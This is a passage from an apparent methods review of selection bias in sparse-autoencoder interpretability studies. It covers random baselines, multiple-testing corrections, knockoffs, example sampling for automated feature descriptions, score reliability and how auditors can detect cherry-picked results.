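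The paper also shows how much the result depends on the baseline. Using 1,000 sentences, the researchers trained probes to predict sentiment from each layer of the trained BERT. All of them did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives each word a distinctive pattern, so a probe can learn which words go with good reviews. BERT may still represent sentiment, but a probe's accuracy alone is not evidence that the network has learned to compute it. When the task was to identify parts of speech, probes on the trained model's middle layers did beat those on the random copies.

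For a third task, predicting a place's location from its name, the researchers kept the model's word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. The trained model's last layers did better than the randomised ones, so on this task a real finding remained after the control.

### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one of their baselines, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, while the rest of the SAE trained normally. They drew 200 live features at random from each SAE and had GPT-4o-mini describe each one from up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly. A separate GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 100 texts activated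 the feature. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the constrained one 0.87.

They conclude that current scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The comparison supports this, but the baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any concept perpendicular to that starting direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constrained SAE had considerable room to learn. In a harsher baseline, the researchers fixed the encoder weights at random values. These weights largely determine the texts on which each feature fires. Only about 30% of the features in that baseline scored above 0.7.

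The headline figures for other measures also involve selection, because each uses whichever baseline did best on that measure. For predicting a concept from a single feature, the best baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72. For editing one fact about a subject without disturbing others, a different baseline was best, scoring 0.73 against the trained SAE's 0.72. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the first measure and 20 of 30 on the second, though often by a small margin.

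If a researcher reports that their picked features score 0.90, the relevant baseline is now much closer to 0.87 than to 0.5. The score shows that the descriptions fit the texts, but it is weak evidence that the features are the units in which the model computes. Korznikov and colleagues scored random features, not ones picked for a decision, so a fairer comparison would run the same selection rule on a constrained SAE and score the features it picks.

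Their results do not affect the gap between picked and random features in a blind rating, since both come from the same dictionary. They don't affect a measured ablation either, because removing a direction changes the output by the amount the researcher observes, whether or not training shaped that direction.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. If SAEs behave similarly on real networks, even a random sample from the dictionary over-represents the model's most common features, and we can't detect this with controls taken from the same dictionary.

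### Testing thousands of features at once

A control for a whole set of features gives a single p-value. To say which individual features are related to an outcome, a researcher has to test each one. With 16,384 features and a threshold of 0.05, about 819 will pass even if none is related to the outcome.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.000003 here. This limits the chance of any false hit to 5%, but it can miss many real relations. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false hits among the reported features to a chosen level q.

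1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m features and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with kq/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no greater than kq/m.
4. Report the first k features.

Suppose there are ten features and q is 0.10.

| Rank k | p-value | kq/m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
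| 5 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.130 | 0.06 |

If the remaining four p-values are also above their thresholds, the procedure selects five features. The third is included even though its p-value is above its own threshold, because the fifth p-value is below its threshold. A Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 would select only the first.

The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain technical sense. Features that fire in place of one another may violate this condition. Dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m makes the guarantee hold under any form of dependence, but with 16,384 features the divisor is about 10.3. The researcher must also include in m every feature they looked at. Picking the 100 features with the largest correlations and then testing them on the same data with m set to 100 would undo the correction.

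Shuffling needs many repetitions here. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so for 16,384 features and q = 0.1, Benjamini-Hochberg will report either at least 164 features or none.

### Knockoffs

The knockoff method tests each feature against a synthetic counterpart. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applies it to Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative.

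1. For each feature, generate a knockoff with the same pattern of correlations with the other features, without using the labels.
2. Fit one regression that predicts the label from all the features and knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, calculate W, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.
4. Find the smallest threshold t that satisfies the condition below, and report every feature with W of at least t.

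(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

A feature that adds no information about the label is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of features that score far below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many score far above them by chance.

The study kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features, set q to 0.1, and selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. At most 11 features can have lost to their controls by 0.158 or more, because 12 losses would have given 13/129, just over 0.1. The activity filter did not use the labels, so it doesn't invalidate the test, but the result covers only 1.6% of the dictionary.

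The guarantee requires knockoffs that are statistically interchangeable with the original features. The study generated them as though the features were normally distributed, but SAE features are never negative and usually zero. One selected feature was active on only 5.2% of sentences, while a knockoff generated this way would almost never be exactly zero. If the regression treats the two differently, an irrelevant feature may no longer be as likely to beat its knockoff as to lose to it, and the share of false discoveries could exceed 10%. A researcher can check for this by repeatedly shuffling the labels and rerunning the method. Shuffling makes every feature irrelevant, so the method should select something in at most about 10% of runs.

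The 383 unselected features aren't necessarily noise, though the study interprets them that way. The sample may have been too small to detect some of them, and others may duplicate information in another feature. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant". A feature is marginally irrelevant if it is statistically independent of the outcome, conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide, and causally irrelevant if changing it does not affect the outcome. Knockoffs test conditional relevance. If two features always fire together and both track sentiment, each is conditionally irrelevant, although either would predict sentiment well alone. The study acknowledges that its method finds associations, not causes.

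It also reports that W was on average 5.4 times as large for the selected features as it typically was for the rest. This comparison is circular, because W was used to select the features. Even with normally distributed noise, keeping the top quarter of values would give a ratio of about 2.

### Why very large samples make trivial features significant

Corrections for multiple testing limit false positives, but they don't screen out real relations too small to matter, which become easier to detect as the sample grows. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, encountered this problem when using SAEs to find the effects of an experimental treatment in images. SAE features often respond slightly to concepts other than their main one. They prove that with enough data, every feature with such a slight response will pass the test, even after a Bonferroni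 correction, because the test statistic grows with the square root of the sample size while the cut-off depends only on the number of features.

They illustrate this with a leak of 0.01 standard deviations, meaning that a feature is stronger by that much in texts about medicine than in an equal number of other texts. A random medical text would have a higher activation than a random other text only 50.3% of the time. With n texts in total, the expected test statistic is 0.005√n, and the Bonferroni cut-off for 16,384 features is about 4.67. With 10,000 texts, the expected statistic is 0.5, so the feature would almost never pass the cut-off. With about 870,000 texts it would pass half the time, and with two million, 99% of the time. Studies that treat each token as a separate observation easily reach such sample sizes.

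Mencattini and colleagues propose keeping the significant feature with the largest effect, testing the others again while controlling for it, and repeating until no other feature is significant. This removes features that are significant only because they correlate with the strongest one, provided that the strongest one captures the effect fully. If it captures only part of the effect, the correlated features can still test as significant. A simpler precaution is to set the smallest difference that would matter, such as 0.2 standard deviations, before looking at the data, and to test whether each feature's difference exceeds it. With this test, collecting more texts makes a feature with a difference of 0.01 less likely to pass.

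## Choosing the examples on which explanations are written and scored

After picking the features, a researcher also chooses which texts to show to the person or language model that describes each feature, and which texts to test the description on. A poor choice can make a description look accurate when it misses most of what the feature responds to. Control features don't reveal this problem if the researcher chooses texts for them in the same way.

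### Automated scoring, step by step

Most studies use some version of the procedure that Paulo and colleagues applied to their dictionaries.

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record where each feature fires and how strongly.
2. Take 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the feature fires, and mark the active tokens.
3. Ask a language model for a short description of what the marked tokens and passages have in common.
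4. Collect test passages, 100 that activate the feature and 100 that don't.
5. Give a second language model the description and the test passages, and have it predict which ones activate the feature.
6. Compare its predictions with the recorded activations.

The result is the detection score, which is about 0.5 for random guessing. The fuzzing score tests marked tokens instead of whole passages. In an older method, simulation, the second model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Simulation takes at least five times as many tokens as detection, so researchers have usually run it on a few passages, many of them the ones where the feature is strongest.

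The selection happens in steps 2 and 4. If both steps use only the strongest passages, the test can't detect what the description leaves out.

### A description that fits only the strongest passages

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 passages in a collection activate a feature. The feature responds to many kinds of lateness, including delayed flights, missed deadlines and overdue library books. Its ten strongest passages are all about delayed flights, so a language model given only those ten passages explains the feature as "flight delays". The collection has 150 passages about flight delays, and 120 of them activate the feature. If a researcher sorts the 1,000 activating passages by strength into ten groups of 100, the strongest group contains 80 of the 120, the next three contain 25, 10 and 5, and the other six contain none.

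Precision is the share of passages matching the description that activate the feature, here 120/150 or 80%. Recall is the share of activating passages that match the description, here 120/1,000 or 12%. A broader description, "lateness of any kind", matches 950 of the activating passages, including the ten strongest, but also 2,970 of the 99,000 inactive ones. The table gives the expected result of each test.

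| Test passages | "Flight delays": recall | "Flight delays": precision | "Lateness": recall | "Lateness": precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 strongest, 10 random inactive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 10 from each strength group, 100 random inactive | 12% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Whole collection | 12% | 80% | 95% | 24% |

On the strongest passages the narrow description looks perfect. Sampling the whole range reveals its low recall, but both small tests overstate precision, because half of their passages activate the feature, compared with 1% of the collection. A researcher can correct for this with

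precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))

where r is the recall, f the share of inactive passages that match the description, and π the share of all passages that activate the feature. For the broad description, r is 0.95, f is 0.03 and π is 0.01, which gives 24%.

One defence of using the strongest passages is that weak activations usually affect the output less. Suppose the average strength is 10 in the strongest group and 1 in each of the others. Passages about flight delays, which are 12% of the activating passages, then account for about 44% of the total activation. The 44% is more relevant to a claim about influence, but it is still far below the 100% that the first test suggests.

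### Comparing top, random and stratified samples

Paulo and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the 40 passages used to write a description: the passages that activate the feature most strongly, a random draw from all activating passages, and a stratified draw, which takes passages from every part of the strength range. They scored descriptions of more than 500 features, always using ten passages from each tenth of the range and 100 inactive passages. The table shows the median scores. The embedding score measures how well a small model can retrieve the activating passages by their similarity to the description.

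| Passages shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stratified | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Descriptions written from the strongest passages were better at rejecting inactive passages, but their accuracy fell faster as activations weakened. The median loss on fuzzing and detection was only 0.02 to 0.04, and these descriptions did best on the embedding score. Most features therefore seem less lopsided than the invented feature.

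The differences can be much larger for individual features. One feature's description, when written from its strongest passages, covered buffers that separate or protect things and had a detection score of 0.74. The description written from the whole range added cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93. For another feature, the strongest passages led to a description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89. A random sample led the language model to describe prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity instead, and the score dropped to 0.54.

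### Descriptions that change with the corpus

The choice of text collection matters, as well as the choice of passages within it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT's last layer. In text from the question site Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, the top sentences described someone taking out an object, such as a business card from a pocket.

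Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a BERT neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. Across four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. But annotators found patterns about as often, 82% of the time, when the sets were chosen using random directions instead of neurons. The researchers attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the most extreme sentences come from a different cluster in each. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

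Figures from neurons and random directions may not apply to SAE features. Paulo and colleagues found that changing the text collection hardly affected the median detection score for SAE features, which was 0.74 on one large web collection and 0.76 on the Pile, another broad mixture of text. But the scores of individual features could still have changed a lot.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, give examples of such changes. One feature's description was about products, services and technical processes on the Pile, and about disclosures and directives on Wikipedia. Its simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. Another feature's description concerned bacteria and infection on the Pile but computer viruses on a collection of program code, and both scored well. That feature may respond to infection in a broad sense, with each collection revealing a part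 of it.

### How much of a score comes from the pipeline

van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores depend on such choices, using SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They varied one thing at a time: the corpus (four collections), the draw of passages (five draws of ten from a feature's 100 strongest), the language model that writes the description (two), the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases) and the SAE architecture (three). They aimed for about 250 features per experiment. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used purity, which measures whether the passages that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that express the described concept.

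The table gives each source's percentage of the variance in scores, for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Describing model | Wording | SAE architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

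The paper's main text gives slightly different shares, such as 11% instead of 15% for the largest effect of architecture. In both sets of figures, the four pipeline choices together account for a far larger share than architecture. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between published scores may come from the pipelines and not the SAEs.

This conclusion is safer for individual features than for averages. A feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another, so architecture can affect the comparison only by shifting the average score. Changing the corpus also raises some features' scores and lowers others', and these changes partly cancel in an average. On Pythia, mean simulation scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across the architectures and from 0.57 to 0.71 across the corpora, so architecture shifted the average about as much as the corpus did.

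The share for draws also needs caution. Independent random draws should give nearly the same mean over about 240 features, but on Pythia the mean simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. The five draws ranked in the same order on Apertus, with similar means. Something that affected all features at once, such as a shared random seed, probably differed between draws. Detection scores show no such pattern, with means between 0.61 and 0.63 on Pythia.

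Individual detection scores were still unstable. Their reliability, as defined earlier for the winner's curse, was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus when only the draw changed, 0.15 and 0.41 when only the corpus changed, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when only the describing model or the wording changed. The ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten from another draw no more than chance could explain. This is partly because each test used only ten active and ten inactive passages, so one different answer moved the score by 0.05, about as much as features typically differed from each other. A researcher who picks the "most interpretable" features from one such run is therefore picking largely on noise, and the winner's curse will make those features' scores too high.

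The corpus also determines which features a researcher can score. Of 300 features sampled from the Pythia dictionary, 258 had at least one activating passage in 10,000 passages from the Pile, 236 in a cleaned web collection, 223 in program code and 215 in Wikipedia. The corpus comparison used only the 190 features that had one in all four. Requiring ten activating passages would have left 143 features on the Pile and 121 in all four. On Apertus, the same requirement would have cut the number of usable features by 51%. An average score reported for a dictionary may therefore leave out more than half of the sampled features.

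### Texts that should activate the feature but don't

Random inactive passages make an easy test. A feature that fires on flight delays in news reports but not in travel reviews would still pass as a "flight delays" feature, because 100 random passages are unlikely to include a travel review about flight delays. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for this directly by measuring a feature's sensitivity, the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. In the invented example, the feature fires on 120 of the 150 passages about flight delays, so its sensitivity to that topic is 80%. This is the same quantity as the description's precision.

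Their test doesn't use a description, so an inaccurate one can't affect the result.

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the feature: the ten strongest and five drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be drawn.
2. Have a language model write ten new texts like them.
3. Run the original model on the new texts and record the share that activate the feature.

Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity in a dictionary of about one million features for Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well, but sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with an automated interpretability score. Of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts they seemed to represent, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth.

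The language model might have written unsuitable texts, so people compared some of them with real activating texts without knowing which were which. They judged the generated texts "indistinguishable" from a feature's real activating texts in 79% of the 62 cases where the generated text had failed to activate the feature, and in 83% of the 24 cases where it had succeeded. The samples are small, but poor generated texts probably do not explain most of the failures.

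Features in larger dictionaries were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of one million. The trend held after controlling for how often features fire. It also appeared in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues tested at smaller sizes.

These figures cover only features that passed two filters. A feature needed 15 activating texts in two million tokens, and at least 90% of its texts had to still activate it after being cut to a few words on either side of the activating word. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 passed. Rare features and those that depend on long contexts are mostly missing, and they could be more or less sensitive than the features that passed. Because the examples came mainly from the strongest activations, the test also gives little information about whether a feature fires reliably on the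 kinds of text that activate it weakly.

### Describing features from the task that picked them

The choice of texts misleads most when a researcher picks features using a narrow task and describes them from the same task's prompts. Suppose a researcher uses attribution on the capital-city prompts to pick 200 features. Sixty respond only to capitals, and the other 140 respond to something broader, such as place names, question marks or lists of options. Because every prompt is about a capital, all 200 could receive descriptions that mention capital cities. The researcher would then report that the model answers these questions using features for capitals, although only 30% of the picked features are specific to capitals.

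Choosing features for their relevance to a task favours those that are active on the task's prompts, including general features that would be active on many other tasks. Taking examples only from those prompts then leaves out the texts that would show these features are general. For example, if every prompt is a question about a capital city with a list of options, a feature that responds to lists of options can be explained as "questions about capital cities". Held-out prompts from the same template do not reveal the error, because they are also about capitals. Adding web passages on which the feature is inactive may not reveal it either, because the wrong explanation still separates the prompts from ordinary web text perfectly.

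A description based on the task's prompts can still support the claim that, on these prompts, a feature fires at the letter before the right city, provided that the researcher compares that position with others in the same prompts. To say what the feature represents in general, the researcher needs a second description based on general text.

### A sampling procedure and its price

The following procedure avoids describing a feature only from its strongest passages or only from the task that picked it.

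1. Choose a broad text collection that played no part in picking the features. Count the picked features that fire too rarely in it to be described, and keep them in the total.
2. Divide the collection into two halves by document, one for writing descriptions and one for testing them.
3. In the first half, sort each feature's activating passages by strength into ten groups of equal size. Draw four from each, mark the active tokens and have a language model write the description. Paulo and colleagues found no gain from showing 60 passages instead of 40.
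4. From the second half, draw ten passages from each strength group, 100 random inactive ones and 100 near misses. Near misses can be inactive passages that activate a feature with a similar direction, or new texts like those in the sensitivity test.
5. Calculate recall for each strength group and overall. With ten passages, the standard error for one group can be as high as 16 percentage points, but for the average of all ten groups it is at most 5.
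6. Estimate precision from the random inactive passages with the formula above, and report the results on near misses separately.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new draws. van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating scores with a reliability below 0.5 with caution.

The groups in step 3 should contain equal numbers of passages. If the researcher divides the range of strength into equal intervals instead, the weakest interval may contain most of the passages, and a plain average over the intervals will give those passages too little weight.

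The extra compute is small. Testing 200 picked features on 300 passages per feature costs less than $4 in total at the prices Paulo and colleagues give for detection with Llama 3.1 70B.

The larger drawback is that descriptions can become less specific. Passages from the whole range can lead to a description like "lateness of any kind", which covers almost everything that activates the feature, but three quarters of the passages it matches don't activate it. They can also hide a clear pattern, as they did for the feature for food and leftovers. The researcher can limit these problems by also writing a description from the strongest passages and reporting how both perform on the same test. If they publish only the better description, they should choose it on one set of passages and score it on another to avoid the winner's curse.

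## Reporting the selection and reading limitations sections

A reader who knows how a study picked its features can often correct its figures, or at least tell whether they are too high or too low. A useful disclosure gives the selection rule and enough numbers to work out how the rule affected the result. The common caveat "our features may not be representative" is true of almost every study and gives readers no way to correct the reported figure.

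Four papers show how much disclosures differ. They are hand-picked examples, so they can't show how common each practice is.

### What readers can do with a disclosure

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. Lee then searched a dictionary of 16,384 features for ones that responded more to one label than to the others, picked two per label, and plotted their activity on the same 85 statements. Lee states in the figure caption that the same statements were used to select and display the features, and calls the features "correlational candidates, not established semantic detectors".

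Lee also gives the firing rates, so readers can check how surprising the patterns are. Feature 753 fired on three of the 32 paradoxes (9%) and on none of the other 53 statements. If a feature fires on three of the 85 statements at random, the chance that all three are paradoxes is about 5%. With 20 such features in the dictionary, the chance that at least one looks like a paradox feature would be 64%.

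The real risk is probably higher, because many of the statements are variations on the same case. Lee started from 17 puzzling cases, eight of them paradoxes, and wrote each in four versions alongside a coherent control. Suppose a feature responds only to the wording of one case, such as the barber who shaves everyone who does not shave himself, and does not fire on the control. All the statements it fires on will have the same label, so it has an 8 in 17 chance of looking like a paradox feature.

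Another analysis in the same paper handles selection more strictly. At layer 18, a probe separated coherent from other statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (chance is 0.5). Lee tested the probe on families left out of training and corrected the p-value for having tried 35 depths in the model, to get 0.018. The correction does not apply to the accuracy, which is probably somewhat too high because it is the highest of 35.

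A disclosure can also depend on a single word. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the combined output of the attention heads in a layer. Two of the researchers rated 30 randomly drawn live features from each dictionary, and in GPT-2 they found 80% interpretable on average. An appendix explains that the percentage excludes dead features, defined as those that never activate in 100,000 inputs. The limitations section doesn't mention this exclusion.

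This is the right denominator for Kissane and colleagues' claim, which is about live features. A reader who wants to know about the whole dictionary also needs the number of dead features, which isn't in the results table. If the dead share were 2%, 35% or 65%, as in the three dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, then 78%, 52% or 28% of the dictionary would be interpretable. By comparison, the standard error of the 80% is only about two percentage points.

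Kissane and colleagues also report that most live features were interpretable in every dictionary they tried. They give a confidence interval for each dictionary, and three of the 14 intervals extend below 50%. At layer 8 of GPT-2, for example, the estimate is 60% and the interval runs from 41% to 77%. The claim is probably true of most of the dictionaries, but samples of 30 are too small to establish it for all of them.

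Sometimes a paper's caveats weaken its headline claim. Kissane and colleagues wanted to find out how many of GPT-2's 144 attention heads have several unrelated roles, so they examined the ten features most closely tied to each head. They found that all ten were closely related in only 14 heads, and estimate that "at least 90%" of heads have more than one role. Further roles could lie outside the top ten, which would make 90% too low. But they also acknowledge that they may have missed a pattern connecting the ten features, which would make 90% too high, so the evidence doesn't support "at least".

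Guo and colleagues disclose how they chose their Turkish example and report the same comparison for all 28 combinations of model and task, so readers can see where the example falls. Attribution won in 23 of the 28, by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, while its margin in the example was 0.155. Under their selection rule, the example had to be one where attribution won, but its margin was not unusually large. The average is also uncertain, since its interval ran from −0.18 to 1.44 when Guo and colleagues allowed for the choice of tasks as well as prompts.

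### Choosing easy tasks

Researchers also select the tasks they study. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark, and used an automatic method to find the smallest circuit that could do each one. They then interpreted by hand the circuits for three tasks, which they say they chose for their "apparent simplicity".

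The claim that people can understand the circuits rests mainly on the three chosen tasks. Even if all three interpretations are correct, anywhere from 15% to 100% of the 20 tasks could have circuits that people can understand. The choice of three could not have inflated the finding that circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in comparable ordinary models, because that figure is an average across all 20 tasks.

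Gao and colleagues are "confident" in their account of the quotation-mark circuit, whose main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network. They are "reasonably confident" about a circuit that counts nested brackets. Its main parts have 283 connections, and the simplified description omits another 59 parts with 1,217 connections. They present the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, as only partly interpretable. If these three were the tasks that looked simplest, the other 17 are probably harder on average.

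In their limitations section, Gao and colleagues warn that the method may not scale beyond small models and simple tasks, but they don't mention choosing three of the 20 tasks to interpret. Other researchers can measure the effect of that choice, because Gao and colleagues released their circuits and report spending about one researcher-day on each interpretation. Interpreting five of the other 17, drawn at random, would take one researcher about a week.

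Sharkey and colleagues call the wider habit "streetlight interpretability", after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there. Sampling features at random within a task doesn't correct for it, because researchers have already chosen an easy task. If a team tries ten tasks, finds a clear circuit in three and publishes those three, readers will see three successes in three attempts.

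Using the same task repeatedly can have a similar effect. Kissane and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Munigety all studied sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives a gift. A shared task makes methods easier to compare, but if researchers keep only the methods that work on it, success on that task becomes weaker evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

Researchers have good reason to start with clear cases, because they can judge a new method only where they can tell whether its answer is right. In the gift sentences, earlier researchers had found that the model uses the position of the repeated name, but they hadn't found what it records about that position. Kissane and colleagues found three features suggesting that the model tracks only whether the name comes before or after "and".

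They then tested this idea without the SAE, by replacing the output of two attention layers with output from altered prompts. On their scale, removing the output altogether would score 0%. When the altered prompts had different names and extra text but the same order around "and", the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", it kept 43%. This test is informative no matter how the researchers found the three features.

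Understanding the bracket circuit alone was also enough to correctly predict a weakness. The circuit averages a signal over the whole context, so Gao and colleagues expected a long enough list to dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly. This happened in the sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

The defence works for claims that a method can succeed or that a mechanism exists, but not for claims about how often a method succeeds. To support a claim about frequency, a researcher needs to list the tasks in advance, draw from the list at random, and report every attempt, including those that produced no explanation.

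### Can an auditor detect cherry-picking?

If researchers don't disclose their selection, readers may try to detect it from the results. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for decisions such as loan applications. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, such as a higher income, that would have changed the decision. The same decision can have many valid counterfactual explanations, so a lender could present one about income and withhold one showing that the applicant's gender mattered.

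Their definition starts from a set of models F, a set of explanation methods M and a score u that measures how good an explanation is. For an applicant x, the candidates are all the explanations that these models and methods produce:

E(x) = {m(f, x) : f in F, m in M}

The lender ranks the candidate explanations by u, with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first. This definition does not depend on motive, so an explanation drawn at random from the candidates would usually count as cherry-picked.

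Suppose a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. One candidate explanation raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender. Another raises her income to €26,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age. If the score favours changing as few inputs as possible, the first candidate is selected because it changes two inputs and the second changes three. A lender who wants to hide the role of gender can look at both candidates and then switch to a score that favours the smallest distance between rescaled inputs. The second candidate is then selected, because its distance is 1.025 and the first candidate's is 1.044. Hinns and colleagues call it "omittance" when a provider conceals part of the real procedure in this way.

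What an auditor can detect depends on how much of the procedure they can see.

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The stated models, methods, random seeds and score, with code | Whether the explanation ranks first under the stated procedure |
| Partial | The same, but with the model or some seeds missing | Whether some version of the procedure could have produced the explanation |
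| Explanations only | The published explanations | Very little, unless they contradict a known limit of the model |

Hinns and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset of census records. They generated ten candidates per person, then picked explanations using a hidden score that avoided changes to sex, relationship or marital status. When the stated score was based on distance, an auditor with full access could see that some of the explanations didn't rank first. When the stated score was the number of changed inputs, many candidates tied, and there were no discrepancies among the first ten people but eight among the first 100. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random people has a 43% chance of missing the manipulation, and needs to check 36 to have a 95% chance of catching it.

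Partial access makes detection harder because ordinary variation between random seeds can hide the selection. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could change any input and the other could change only non-sensitive inputs. The restricted run needed fewer changes on average in 25 pairs, so it looked better on the measure an auditor might use to detect the restriction.

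An auditor who sees only the explanations cannot detect selection unless they can assume something about the models, methods or score, because any explanation could rank first under some combination of the three. They might still catch a lender who claims to use a linear model but publishes a set of explanations that no single linear model could produce.

Finding one better candidate proves cherry-picking, but ruling it out requires checking every candidate. Reproducing the published result exactly shows only that the stated procedure can produce it, and the provider may have tried many other procedures first. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the choices beforehand, with declared seeds, a stated computing budget and shared standards for each field.

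### How far this applies to features inside a model

The experiments mainly used one dataset and one program for generating counterfactuals, and they concerned input variables. Part of the auditor's job is easier for features inside a model, because a dictionary is finite. Anyone with the model, the SAE and the prompts can compute the attribution of all 16,384 features and check whether the published ones rank highest. If the model is closed, outsiders usually have only the published explanations.

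The definition also needs adjusting, because a study of features normally reports a figure for a set of features rather than the single best explanation. A feature that ranks 5,000th would count as cherry-picked under the original definition, although a random sample should include such features. It makes more sense to call a set cherry-picked if it differs from the set that the stated rule would produce.

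The problem of unreported selection applies directly to features. Suppose a team tries four ranking scores at each of five layers, rates the top 20 features from each ranking and publishes only the ranking with the most interpretable features. If each highly ranked feature has a 60% chance of being interpretable, whichever ranking is used, the best of the 20 rankings will still show about 80% on average. An auditor who reruns the published ranking will get the same 20 features and the same 80%. To detect the selection effect, the auditor would need a record of the other 19 rankings or would have to rate the features just below the top 20 in the published ranking.

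### Fixing thresholds beforehand

Guo and colleagues call an analysis prespecified if they fixed both the quantity and the decision rule before computing the outcome, and they list which of their analyses meet this standard. One of the listed analyses, which failed its criterion, tested whether interactions between features account for more than half of the error in the straight-line estimate when a whole set is ablated. The criterion required this in at least three of the four models, and they found it in one. Without a fixed criterion, they could have presented that one model as an interesting finding and said little about the rest.

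A fixed rule also makes exclusions easier to trust. To check their results on a second dictionary for each model, Guo and colleagues required that the dictionary leave no more than a set share of the variance unexplained. The second GPT-2 dictionary left 73% unexplained, above its limit of 28%, so they excluded it. If they had decided this after seeing the results, a reader might reasonably have suspected them of hiding an unfavourable one.

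They released their analysis plans with the code, so readers can compare what they planned with what they report. This alone does not prove when they wrote the plans. A public, time-stamped registration would, although it wouldn't reveal experiments that a team ran before registering.

The main drawback of a preset threshold is that researchers may know too little to choose a good one. Guo and colleagues decided in advance what would count as a breakdown of the straight-line estimate of a steering effect, and no step of up to ten standard deviations met that criterion. They then added unplanned steps scaled to each feature's largest activation, and the estimate was badly wrong for most features at the biggest of these. If they had kept to the plan, they would have missed an important limit of their method.

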